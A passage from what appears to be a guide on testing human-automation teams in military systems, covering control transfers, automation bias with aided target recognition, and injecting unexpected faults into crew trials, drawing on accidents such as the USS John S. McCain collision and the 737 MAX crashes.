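| The drone boat | 3 | 2 | 2 | 24 | 120 |
| With a second shore station | 4 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 240 |
| With a weapon as well | 4 | 3 | 2 | 72 | 360 |
| With a backup mode as well | 4 | 3 | 3 | 108 | 540 |

Adding one shore station doubles the number of transfers to test. On the McCain, five stations and three steering modes (automatic, computer-assisted and backup manual) would give 60 transfers for steering alone. If a transfer can also change the mode, as it did that morning, there are up to 180.

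### Choosing which transfers to run

Most of these cases can be tested without a crew. In the drone-boat example, ten of the 24 transfers must be impossible, and an engineer can program a computer to attempt each one thousands of times. The tester ranks the other 14 by the worst possible result of a failure and by how little time anyone would have to correct it.

Six of the 14 are urgent takeovers under tow, when a mistake could capsize a boat within seconds. Another two give the software control of the engine and steering at sea, after which nobody is commanding the boat directly. Testing these eight under five conditions takes 40 runs. At ten minutes each, the runs would take a crew just under seven hours, spread over two days to avoid tiring them. The remaining six can wait for routine training sessions.

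The ranking must be based on the modes that crews actually choose. A tester who had read only the McCain's official guidance would have given backup manual mode a low priority because it was meant for emergencies.

Testers can also catch accidental transfers without adding rows to the matrix. After every transfer, they check who controls each function, which mode it is in and how it is set. On the McCain, checking only the throttles would have missed that steering control had also moved, and checking only who controlled the throttles would have missed that they were no longer linked.

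### Making the transfer difficult

The worst time to lose the link is halfway through a transfer. Suppose a shore operator offers control of a boat to its captain, who accepts, but the acceptance never reaches the shore. If the shore station keeps control until it receives an answer, both people believe they have control. If it gives up control as soon as it sends the offer, a lost offer leaves nobody in control. Extra confirmations do not solve this, because the last message can always get lost. If the boat stores the official record of who has control, it won't take commands from both people, but they can still disagree about whose commands it is taking. Designers therefore have to decide what the boat does when a transfer is incomplete, such as stopping its engine if it is under tow. Testers should cut the link after each step to see whether the boat does this and whether both people realise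 what it has done.

An order sent before a transfer of control can arrive after it. To test for this, the tester has the shore operator order a turn, delays the message by a few seconds, and gives the captain control before it arrives. The boat should ignore the old order.

A test of simultaneous commands has two people try to take control within a second of each other, or has one take control while the other is still giving orders. Steering control on the USS John S. McCain moved between stations three times in 26 seconds, and the Singapore investigators thought this probably added to the confusion, even though the stations were talking over headsets.

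In these tests, the person taking over is not briefed on the scenario, arrives after the problem has started, and gets only the information that a real crew would pass on. The watch on USS Gettysburg, for example, did not know that its IFF was failing. On the McCain, the first sailor reached aft steering at 05:21:55, and the station took control 66 seconds later. Someone who has watched the whole scenario will do better than that sailor could.

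In some runs, testers should also transfer a function without anyone asking for the transfer. Other runs should include a real steering failure, or crews will learn to treat every loss of steering as a misplaced control. Recent experience affects what people look for. In one of the Navy's four scares, a crew that had experienced steering trouble before mistook a compass fault for a loss of steering and made a risky and unnecessary breakaway from the ship alongside.

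### What to record

A computer log of who has control is essential, but it would have shown no gap on the McCain, because some station had steering at every moment. For the 142 seconds from 05:20:39 to 05:23:01, the lee helm had steering and nobody on the bridge knew it. Testers therefore have to compare the log with who people believe has control.

| Measure | How to record it | Example from the accidents |
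|---|---|---|
| Time without a controller | Time when the log shows nobody in control, plus time when the party in control does not know it | 142 seconds on the McCain |
| Time with two controllers | Time when the system obeys two parties, or when two people both believe they have control | None of the three accidents gives a clear figure |
| Settings mismatch | Difference between the receiver's controls and the system's state at the moment of transfer | Fuel lever in the middle when it should have been forward at Nogales |
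| Who has control? | Each party answers separately for each function, and testers compare the answers with the log | The McCain's helmsman thought the steering had failed |

The drone boat has two human controllers and two functions, so each run produces four answers. A run should pass only if all four are right, because even a score of 75% could mean that the captain thinks the shore operator controls the engine when the software does. As with questions about modes, testers should ask these questions while the simulator is frozen and its displays are hidden, or immediately after a live run.

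The limit on time without a controller depends on how soon harm would follow. On the McCain, the collision came 199 seconds after steering control moved to another station. If the ship needed 90 seconds to turn clear, the crew had 109 seconds to find out which station had control and start steering from it, and they took longer than that. For a boat on a tow line, the limit might be only two or three seconds, too short for people to sort out who has control. The boat then needs either an automatic engine stop or a switch that the captain can use without anyone else's agreement.

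### How easy should it be to take control?

Requiring the current controller's consent would probably have prevented the accidental transfer on the McCain. But always requiring it would be dangerous when a console has frozen, as at Nogales, or when the software is dragging a boat around a harbour. The NTSB allowed for this when it recommended that the Navy's destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

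One change proposed after the Nogales crash would block any switch between the consoles while their levers were in different positions. Carrigan and colleagues also wanted a warning and a lockout. The NTSB could not judge the proposed change because the operator and the manufacturer had not released the details. A lockout would have prevented that crash, but it could cause another if a frozen console reported the wrong lever position and the pilot could not switch away from it. A different design would keep the aircraft's current settings after a switch and ignore each lever on the new console until the pilot had moved it to match the current setting.

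An emergency takeover that needs no consent can also go wrong, as the mariner with the ringing phone demonstrated. Testers can compare designs by counting how often someone takes control without good reason and how often someone who needs control gets it too late. The trial needs long uneventful periods to reveal unnecessary takeovers and real emergencies to reveal late ones. The programme should set a separate limit for each error, because a design could reduce one error simply by making takeovers very hard or very easy.

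## Testing aided target recognition: wrong cues followed and uncued targets missed

With aided target recognition, the operator stays in control throughout, but the software influences where they look. A soldier searching drone video might see a box appear around a shape under some trees. The soldier has to accept or reject this cue and keep searching the rest of the picture for vehicles the software has missed. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) reports that soldiers using current small drones search large areas of video by eye, and describes work to add the software to these drones.

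When target recognition software marks a tractor as a tank and the operator accepts it, the operator makes a commission error. A Patriot crew made this kind of error when it fired on a friendly jet that the software had classified as a missile. Missing a tank because the software didn't mark it is an omission error. Researchers treat both errors as signs of automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

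### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and decision threshold

Recognition software typically scores each object by how much it resembles a target and marks those above a decision threshold. The hit rate is the share of hostile objects it marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects it marks.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 50 are hostile, and the aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The aid draws boxes around 45 of the hostile objects and misses five. It also draws boxes around 38 (4%) of the 950 harmless objects. The operator therefore sees 83 boxes, and 46% of them are wrong, even though the developer can accurately report a false-alarm rate of 4%.

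If operators accept half of the false cues, they make 19 commission errors. If they miss 60% of the five uncued targets, they make three omission errors.

Engineers can reduce either error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. The table assumes that the scores of hostile and harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width, and that operators behave the same way at every threshold.

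| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Uncued targets | False cues | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 96% | 10% | 2 | 95 | 48 | 1 |
| Original | 90% | 4% | 5 | 38 | 19 | 3 |
| Higher | 80% | 1.4% | 10 | 14 | 7 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold prevents two omission errors but causes 29 more commission errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the programme's pass criterion weights the two types of error.

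Operators probably behave differently at different settings. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), 140 students and online workers clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland, first without help and then with six versions of an aid that placed icons over tanks. The aid's only errors were tanks without icons for some participants and icons over houses for the others.

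People whose aid missed tanks never did worse than they had without it, because they searched for longer. People whose aid marked houses as tanks missed more tanks than they had without it, even though it marked every tank and even when it made relatively few errors. They searched for less time as the number of false icons rose, and the researchers suspected that they were giving up. Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

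The experiment may overstate the harm from false cues. Each false icon replaced a real tank, so the pictures with the most false icons also had the fewest tanks, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The participants were also civilians with no time limit. But if false cues make operators careless, a lower threshold could increase both errors. In the example, the lower setting marks 48 of the 50 hostile objects. If the 95 false cues led operators to overlook even a tenth of those 48, they would miss about six hostile objects in all, twice as many as at the original setting.

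Monfort and colleagues noted that some sensors then in development would let soldiers change the threshold. Soldiers might lower it because a missed target can kill them, so testers need to try the settings soldiers are likely to choose as well as the factory setting.

### How a target-rich range flatters the aid

A test range often has many more targets per hour than a real mission, because range time is expensive. The next table varies only the number of hostile objects. The aid's hit rate stays at 90% and its false-alarm rate at 4%, and operators accept half the false cues and miss 60% of the uncued targets.

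| Hostile objects per 1,000 | Correct cues | False cues | Share of cues that are wrong | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 20 | 4% | 10 | 30 |
| 200 | 180 | 32 | 15% | 16 | 12 |
| 50 | 45 | 38 | 46% | 19 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 40 | 81% | 20 | 1 |

Operators accept one harmless object for every 45 hostile ones on a range where half the objects are hostile, but more than two harmless objects for every hostile one on a mission where 1% are hostile. A unit that had seen only the range results would not expect so many of the objects its operators accept to be harmless.

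The operators' own rates are also likely to change. On the rich range, 96% of cues are right, so accepting them without checking works well and can become a habit. On the mission, operators may tire of false cues and start rejecting correct ones, and they may also search less thoroughly. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people end a search sooner when targets are rare. The paper is about naval operators who look for threats on the sea floor and can search an entire set of sonar images without finding one.

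An aid might strengthen this tendency. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes a model that predicts people will finish searching a target-free image sooner if they have an aid's recommendation. That would save time when the aid is right but produce omission errors when it has missed something. Both would look like improvements in a trial that records only how quickly operators clear each image.

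Testers can recalculate the results afterwards by applying the measured rates to a realistic share of targets, but this does not correct for changes in the operators' behaviour, so at least part of the trial has to use a realistic share. That part also needs realistic surroundings, because the aid's hit and false-alarm rates vary with them. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) warns that current classifiers perform poorly in complex environments that their training data did not capture.

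### Experiments on missed targets

The classic experiment on both errors is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect. The aided students missed events that the computer had not flagged and followed recommendations that were wrong. The students without it did better overall, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the aided students' response rates were far lower.

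People could do the task well from the instruments alone, so the aid could help only a little. The result is good evidence that an aid can reduce attention to other information, but it does not show that soldiers would do better without an aid on targets that are hard to see.

In the same year, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested cues in a task closer to combat, searching simulated terrain for military targets. The cues helped people find cued targets but drew their attention away from more important uncued ones. Smith and colleagues mention that this kind of failure may happen because people stop searching once they have found something, or because they assume the aid has already found everything. Testers cannot detect either problem in a scene with a single target, so some test scenes need a cued target and a more dangerous uncued one close together.

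Soldiers have also benefited from imperfect aids. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched for simulated people in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without an aid. The aid improved detection, especially at night. In some runs it was more likely to mark hostile people than friendly ones, so a mark was a clue that the person was hostile. The soldiers' judgements shifted toward that bias, but less than they should have. The study suggests telling operators about any such bias that testers know of.

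### A null result with naval operators

Smith and colleagues tested 36 active-duty personnel who had trained for undersea searches. The participants looked for objects in sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. They had no cues in one session and cues from a target recognition aid in the other three. The aid imitated the performance of systems already in service, including their errors.

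In the sessions when the operators were rested, they found about the same share of the main targets with the cues (79.4%) as without (78.7%). They took 103 minutes with the cues and 89 without, although the evidence that the aid slowed them was weak. They accepted about 27% of the false cues and rejected about 22% of the correct ones.

These operators seem not to have neglected uncued targets. They accepted about 78% of the correct cues they saw, slightly less than their overall hit rate, so they probably did at least as well on the targets the aid missed, though the study did not report that figure separately. Unlike Skitka's students, they had experience of the task and may have kept to their usual search routine whether or not a cue was present.

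The null result does not rule out a small benefit or harm. Each session contained only five main targets, so one miss lowered an operator's score by 20 percentage points. The aid's hit rate is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators did better than the aid would have done alone. The operators' hit rate with the cues stayed close to 80% through the night, but the researchers could not credit the aid for this because nobody worked without it at night.

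Operators can also miss targets by rejecting correct cues, which researchers call disuse of the aid. In the 1,000-object example, operators who rejected 22% of the 45 correct cues would miss another ten hostile objects, compared with three missed through omission errors. A trial that counts only commission and omission errors would leave out most of the targets the team missed.

### Following wrong advice about aircraft

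*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest study of wrong advice, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

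Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it.

A change of answer is an error only if the advice is wrong, so these rates do not measure commission errors. Participants were right in only 53% of the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50%. Trained operators have more to lose by following advice than people who can barely do the task, so testers should not assume that they will behave the same way.

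Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

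Those percentages are out of all such rounds, and the advice was right in about half of them. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The second measure is better for a trial because the first would be lower for a more accurate aid, even if operators were just as likely to follow wrong advice when they received it.

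The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If each of the 702 people had five easier rounds and a 45% chance of AI advice in each, there would be about 1,580 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 the paper counts. A participant who keeps a correct answer that the AI has confirmed has not rejected its advice, so the figure is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

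The cadets' lower rate of commission errors is encouraging, but their training may not be the cause. They answered the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and were right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. Adjusting for skill did not remove the gap in commission errors, but the adjustment may not have captured every difference between the groups. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The experiment also did not test omission errors, because the advice always came after the participant's own answer.

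The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when told that it was still in testing, though the advice was no more accurate in the first case. A tester's opening briefing can therefore change the result, so operators in a trial should be told only what their unit will be told about the aid.

### Designing the trial

The trial needs both aided and unaided searches. Each operator searches some scenes with the aid and others without it, and half the operators start with the aid. Different operators should search each scene with and without the aid, so that testers can compare aided and unaided scores for the same target. As in the breast-screening study, this comparison separates errors caused by reliance on the aid from errors caused by targets being hard to see.

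A third arm with perfect cues shows the most that any aid could contribute. Graybeal used this design with soldiers, who searched some scenes unaided, some with perfect cues and some with cues that pointed slightly to one side of the threat. If operators with perfect cues barely outperform unaided ones, the programme has little to gain from a more accurate algorithm.

Testers also have to plant wrong cues and uncued targets, preferably errors the software made in its component test. Planting too many would teach operators to distrust the aid, which could make them look more careful in the trial than they would be in service. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

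Testers can use realistic error rates if enough operators take part. To measure a 60% miss rate to within ten percentage points, they need about 92 uncued targets. In the original example, 30 of the 600 objects are hostile. The aid fails to cue three of them and falsely cues about 23 other objects. Thirty-one operators who each search 600 objects would therefore provide 93 uncued targets and about 700 false cues. At ten seconds per object, each session would last 100 minutes. Testers would need more operators if decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

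If only 1% of objects are hostile, the same plan would need more than 150 operators. A plan that needs fewer operators keeps the realistic share for most of the session and adds uncued targets near the end, before operators can notice that the aid has become worse. Testers should report the results from the end of the session separately and apply the measured miss rate to the true number of uncued targets.

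The scores then have to be split by what the aid did with each object. The counts below come from the original 1,000-object example.

| What the aid did | Objects | Possible operator error | What the unaided arm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked a hostile object | 45 | Rejects or overlooks a correct cue | How many of these targets operators find without help |
| Left a hostile object unmarked | 5 | Omission error | How many of these targets are hard for anyone to see |
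| Marked a harmless object | 38 | Commission error | How many of these objects fool operators anyway |
| Left a harmless object unmarked | 912 | Takes it for a target | Whether the aid makes operators more or less suspicious of unmarked objects |

An average detection rate can hide both a benefit and a harm. Suppose unaided operators find 80% of all targets. With the aid, they find 84% of the targets it marks and only 44% of the ones it misses. If the aid marks 90% of targets, the average is still 80%, and the aid appears to have no effect. An enemy who learned which vehicles the aid misses could use more of them to avoid detection.

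Testers also have to settle in advance what counts as a harmless object. The naval operators had a false-alarm rate of around 80% both with and without the aid, compared with 4% in the example, but their rate covered only harmless objects they had actively labelled or rejected, not those they had passed over. If testers counted every rock on the sea floor, the same operators would have a tiny false-alarm rate.

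Operators should perform their normal duties during the trial, because those duties take attention away from checking cues. In one simulation, the Army Research Laboratory had participants control a robot and handle communications while an imperfect aid helped them with gunnery. If testers leave out such duties, they will probably record fewer errors than the unit will make in the field.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

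Some experimental evidence supports telling operators how reliable the aid is. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a combat identification aid that could recognise friendly forces only by their transponders, so a target it called "unknown" could be a friend or an enemy. People who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than people who had to work this out for themselves. The programme has to give operators the figure for their own conditions, because an operator who hears "4% false alarms" may not realise that nearly half the boxes are wrong.

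The evidence for confidence displays, which show the software's confidence score for each cue, is weaker. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether these displays help, and the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues showed no significant difference on average. A display may still help with a particular aid if its scores are accurate, which a component test can check before operators see the scores.

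Changing when the cue appears may help more. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites studies of medical images in which readers over-relied on marks most strongly when the marks were present from the start, and less when they appeared after the reader's first decision. A drone operator could search each area before the boxes appear, but that would lose some of the speed the Army wants from the software. A trial could compare the two procedures and measure the time lost and the targets found.

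Retraining is a common response to these errors, but Alberdi (2009) warns that it does not address all their causes. After any remedy, a programme has to measure the split scores again, because more sceptical operators may reject good cues along with bad ones. In the original example, a warning that halved the commission errors would prevent about ten of them. If it also made operators reject one correct cue in ten, they would miss four or five more hostile objects, which is more than all the omission errors they made before the warning.

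## Injecting off-nominal events into trials with real operators

An off-nominal event is a fault, contradiction or unusual situation outside the expected course of a mission. To test how a team handles one, testers can plant a wrong cue among correct ones, cut a data link, make two screens disagree or have the automation change mode. They have to cause these events deliberately because trials are too short to rely on them happening by chance. If a fault occurs in one mission in 500, a trial of 40 missions has about an 8% chance of including it. If the fault would cause only one crew in four to fail, the chance of seeing that failure in the trial is about 2%.

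*Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) reports that designers planning tests with operators tend to include too few off-nominal events or too many. One engineer wanted to demonstrate a system's benefits and feared that unusual events would "contaminate" the routine data. Two designers of alerting systems put an alert in every run, or in about 90% of them, to avoid wasting simulator time. Operators in such a trial expect alerts and will probably respond faster than they would on an ordinary shift.

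### The Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests

Boeing injected a failure into a simulator when it assessed the 737 MAX, but it left out most of what the pilots would see and hear in a real failure. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor on either side showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

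To find out how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing moved the simulated aircraft's stabilizer (the adjustable surface on the tail) as MCAS would have. The pilots saw a wheel beside them turn and the nose drop, and felt the controls get heavier. Boeing told investigators it wanted to measure how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem easily, counter it immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. It rated the hazard "major", a less severe rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

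In the two accidents, the cause was a false sensor reading, which also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) found that Boeing had simulated neither the false reading nor these warnings.

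Three crews faced the real combination, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first, flying for Lion Air in October 2018, countered MCAS several times before the captain cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The problem returned when he restored power, and he cut it again. The crew worked through three checklists and finished the flight. The next crew to fly that aircraft countered more than 20 nose-down inputs in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut stabilizer power, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before the crash, which killed 157 people.

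The NTSB did not establish how pilots would have performed in a more complete simulation, and three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if half of ordinary airline crews would have failed, a test with five crews would have had a 97% chance of showing at least one failure.

Testers can avoid Boeing's mistake by injecting the cause of a failure and letting the system produce the effects. For an IFF failure, they can disconnect the receiver or feed it bad data. A tester who only deletes the friendly symbols from the screen may leave out a warning light that would have helped the crew, or a flood of alerts that would have distracted them.

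### How often pilots miss unexpected events

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 flight-simulator studies in which pilots met an event they had not been told to expect, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 32% of these events. They missed the first event more often than later ones, but only when it was outside the aircraft.

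| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first event | Missed when it was a later event |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the instruments | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

Surprise may not explain the whole gap between 50% and 23%. More of the first-event studies used a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel in the sky, which keeps pilots' eyes inside the cockpit. With this display, pilots missed 55% of first events outside the window, compared with 33% without it. The result for instruments may be flat because pilots know from experience that instruments fail and may half expect it.

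*Predicting the Unpredictable*, a companion paper by Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), looked separately at mistaken instructions from air traffic control. Some were impossible, such as climbing to an altitude below the aircraft's current one. Others were plausible but wrong, such as turning onto an occupied taxiway. When the instructions came only as text, pilots missed 54% of the impossible ones and 85% of the plausible ones. When a controller also spoke them, pilots missed 44% of the impossible ones and 50% of the plausible ones. A trial that plants only absurd errors in an AI aid's output will therefore overestimate how often operators catch its mistakes.

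Every event in these studies had a clear sign the pilot could have seen. But many of the pilots flew alone, and Hooey and colleagues thought a crew of two would probably miss fewer events. The percentages should not be applied directly to a warship's crew, but they give reason to doubt that trained operators will notice a fault just because it is on the screen.

### Choosing the events

Candidate events come from past losses and hazard analysis, including the loss scenarios that STPA turns into test cases. Foyle and Hooey also asked experts and future users for examples in four groups: changes in the surroundings, problems with other people, problems with other equipment, and failures of the system under test. The participants rated how critical each example was. The researchers then looked for a cause that several examples shared, such as complacency, and designed one event to represent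 them. This saves a lot of trial time, since each crew can face only a few events.

Five kinds of event cover most of the failures in earlier accidents. The examples are for an air-defence crew.

| Kind of event | Example | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fault | The IFF stops receiving replies and gives no warning | Notice that no aircraft is replying, and stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy |
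| Conflicting sources | The radar shows an aircraft climbing while another unit reports it diving | Notice the conflict and settle it before firing |
| Misleading but plausible output | The software labels a jet returning to its carrier as a missile | Check the label against the landing schedule |
| Mode change | The system switches from asking permission to firing unless someone stops it | Notice the new mode and change it back |
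| Lost link | The link fails while an order to hold fire is on its way | Realise that the order may not have arrived, and follow the lost-link procedure |

A silent fault mainly tests whether anyone notices it. Conflicting sources are easier to notice, and they test how the crew resolves a disagreement. In one of Foyle and Hooey's simulations, the captain's display showed a false taxi route that the first officer could not see, while a map in front of both pilots showed the correct one. One first officer told the captain sharply that he needed to communicate more.

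Misleading output is the hardest to detect because nothing on the screen looks broken. The crew can catch it only by using information the software lacks, so the tester must ensure that information is available somewhere the crew can get it. If the landing schedule never reached the ship, the trial tests how the schedule was distributed rather than the crew's judgement. That may be worth testing too, as the USS Gettysburg incident showed, but testers should know which they are measuring.

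### Hiding events among routine missions

Foyle and Hooey recommend making 80% to 90% of the runs routine, so that operators settle into normal use and stop looking for faults. The routine runs also provide a baseline. If a crew performed as usual in the minutes before the event, the tester can rule out earlier fatigue or distraction as the cause of a poor response.

Before the trial, the testers rate each event as low, medium or high in disruptiveness, based on its effect on the crew at the time and on later runs. A wrong taxi instruction was rated low, because controllers often amend instructions and this one was corrected within 45 seconds. An aircraft that crossed the pilots' path without appearing on their electronic map was rated medium. It forced them to brake hard, but they blamed a known limit of airport radar and continued to trust the map. The captain's false route was rated high,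 because it could damage both the crew's trust in the system and its teamwork.

Events with low or medium ratings can go anywhere in the main part of the trial, and the most disruptive event goes last. An air-defence crew might work through twelve missions in two days, ten of them routine. One mission, in a different position for each crew, contains a brief loss of the data link and then a wrong label. The silent IFF failure comes in the twelfth mission so that it can't affect later ones.

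Operators should practise an event before a trial only if it needs a response they could not work out for themselves. The pilots in Foyle and Hooey's study had to learn what a new kind of taxiway stop light meant, or their reaction times would have been meaningless. They did not need to practise braking for an aircraft in their way, and doing so would have taught them to look for one.

Some experimenters also give participants a cover story for the trial. *Test Scenarios for Rare Events* (Newman and Foyle, 2003) describes a 1982 experiment in which private pilots believed that researchers were measuring how accurately they navigated. During the flight, a safety pilot closed a valve that fed the gyroscopes, and the instruments showing the aircraft's attitude and heading slowly failed. The pilots said afterwards that the failure had surprised them. In another study, helicopter crews had engine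 failures during a simulator session that they thought was for training. Newman and Foyle suspected that those crews were less surprised, because pilots expect engine failures in a simulator.

Military testers can usually avoid lying outright to the crew. The crew can agree beforehand to a trial that may include equipment faults, as real missions do, without being told which faults or when. This warning makes them a little more likely to expect a fault, but if testers deceive a crew without its consent, the unit may not cooperate next time.

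### Deciding what counts as detection and recovery

Responding to an unexpected event involves noticing it, working out what it is and acting on it. Testers need a separate criterion for each step, written before the first crew arrives. Otherwise, someone who wants the system to pass can count a puzzled look as detection. For the silent IFF failure, the criteria might be:

- **Detection:** within two minutes of the failure, someone says that replies are missing or tests the set on an aircraft known to be friendly.
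- **Diagnosis:** the person who can authorise firing hears that the IFF is not working, and can repeat this when asked.
- **Recovery:** before the next unidentified aircraft comes within range, the crew is using another way to identify it, and the crew fires on no friendly aircraft.

Crew members on the Gettysburg had seen the IFF faults, but that information did not reach the people who needed it, so the ship would have passed the first criterion and failed the second.

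The time limit for noticing an event strongly affects the result. Wickens and colleagues' computer model of where pilots look counted an event as missed if the simulated eye did not reach it within 7.5 seconds. They chose that limit because it fitted earlier data best, and acknowledged that they had no firmer basis for it. As with transfers of control, the limit should depend on how soon harm would follow. If a jet needs three minutes to reach the ship's firing range, and the crew needs one minute to identify it another way, they have two minutes to notice the fault.

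Recorded conversation is useful evidence for all three steps. In the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made the wrong choice more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding. A drop in conversation could therefore warn testers of a problem even in runs that end well.

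### Protecting safety and debriefing the crew

People on board during a live trial experience an injected fault as real, so weapons have to be simulated, and a safety officer who knows the plan needs working instruments and the authority to stop the run. Everyone also needs a code phrase that means "this problem is real", because a crew that has already seen one planted fault may mistake a genuine fire warning for another.

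The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a special control panel from which testers can alter sensor readings, inject software faults and trigger an emergency stop. It also recommends separate monitoring software that takes over from the autonomy under test when a limit is near and puts the vehicle into a safe state. If this software takes over first, a crew that would have reacted too late may never find out. Testers should log when the software took over and count the run as a failure if the crew had not yet acted.

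The fallback procedure needs checking before anyone relies on it. The guidebook reports that analysts used STPA on one uncrewed aircraft after it had passed the required airworthiness and safety reviews, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. One was that a manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might not have been safe.

Testers should begin the debriefing with an open question about what happened, before they reveal what they did. An operator who hears about the fault first may sincerely remember noticing it, even if they didn't. The testers then ask whether the crew had expected a fault and, if so, what gave it away. Finally, they explain every planted event, so that nobody returns to their unit distrusting equipment that works. If commanders punish crews for failing, the next crews will treat the trial as an exam and be on guard from the start.

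### Simulator, live trial or hidden human

Simulators are the obvious place to start because a wrong shot hurts nobody and every crew can face the same event, but people do not always behave in them as they do in the field. Newman and Foyle compare tests of head-up displays, which project flight guidance onto the pilot's view of the outside world. When researchers deliberately misaligned the display with the runway in a simulator, every pilot ignored it and flew by eye. In a real aircraft, a faulty gyroscope misaligned such a display, and the pilot followed it and ignored the outside world, which was dangerous. Pilots did the same when researchers later repeated the misalignment in flight.

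The tasks differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator. It is still a good reason to repeat one or two of the most important events live with a few crews. If their behaviour matches the simulator results, the larger simulator trial becomes more believable.

A third option is to have a hidden person play the AI, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz experiment. This lets a programme test an idea before the software exists and choose exactly when the "software" fails. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), participants steered a simulated spacecraft with "Alice", supposedly an advanced AI. The same experimenter, with an electronically altered voice, played Alice for every team.

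Other experimenters give the hidden operator less freedom. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), the hidden operator could only play recorded answers in a set order, so participants in the same condition got the same answers. *RFM-HRI* (2026) describes a robot that helps people find medical items. The person controlling it pretended only to monitor it, and used a screen with buttons for triggering failures and a log of the outcomes. That experiment collected reactions to failure and did not try to surprise anyone, since four of the five conditions contained a failure. A military tester could use the same kind of screen but trigger far fewer failures.

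Someone playing an AI will tend to make human mistakes and may help a struggling crew without meaning to. No one could imitate software that writes ten battle plans in eight seconds. The method suits early design work, ideally with a script of errors that similar software has made, but an acceptance test needs the real software.

### Military experiments in 2025 and 2026

Militaries have published little about trials in which an AI aid fails without warning while a crew is using it. The Air Force's published accounts of its DASH experiments, for example, do not mention planted errors. Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets advice that was wrong about half the time, but each cadet worked alone, and the errors were too frequent for any one of them to be a surprise.

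The largest recent study, *Black Box Warfare*, used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Contrary to widespread fears of automation bias, participants tended to be reluctant to follow the software, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explanations of the software's output reduced this reluctance. The result concerns willingness to accept recommendations, and someone who generally distrusts an aid can still overlook a wrong recommendation.

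A NATO experiment in late 2025 planted false information outside the aid. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, experienced commanders ordered an attack on a fictional region because of a deepfake news report. The account comes from a company that sells deepfake detection, and it gives no rate. But the event was well chosen, because a plausible false report can mislead a team even when all its equipment works.

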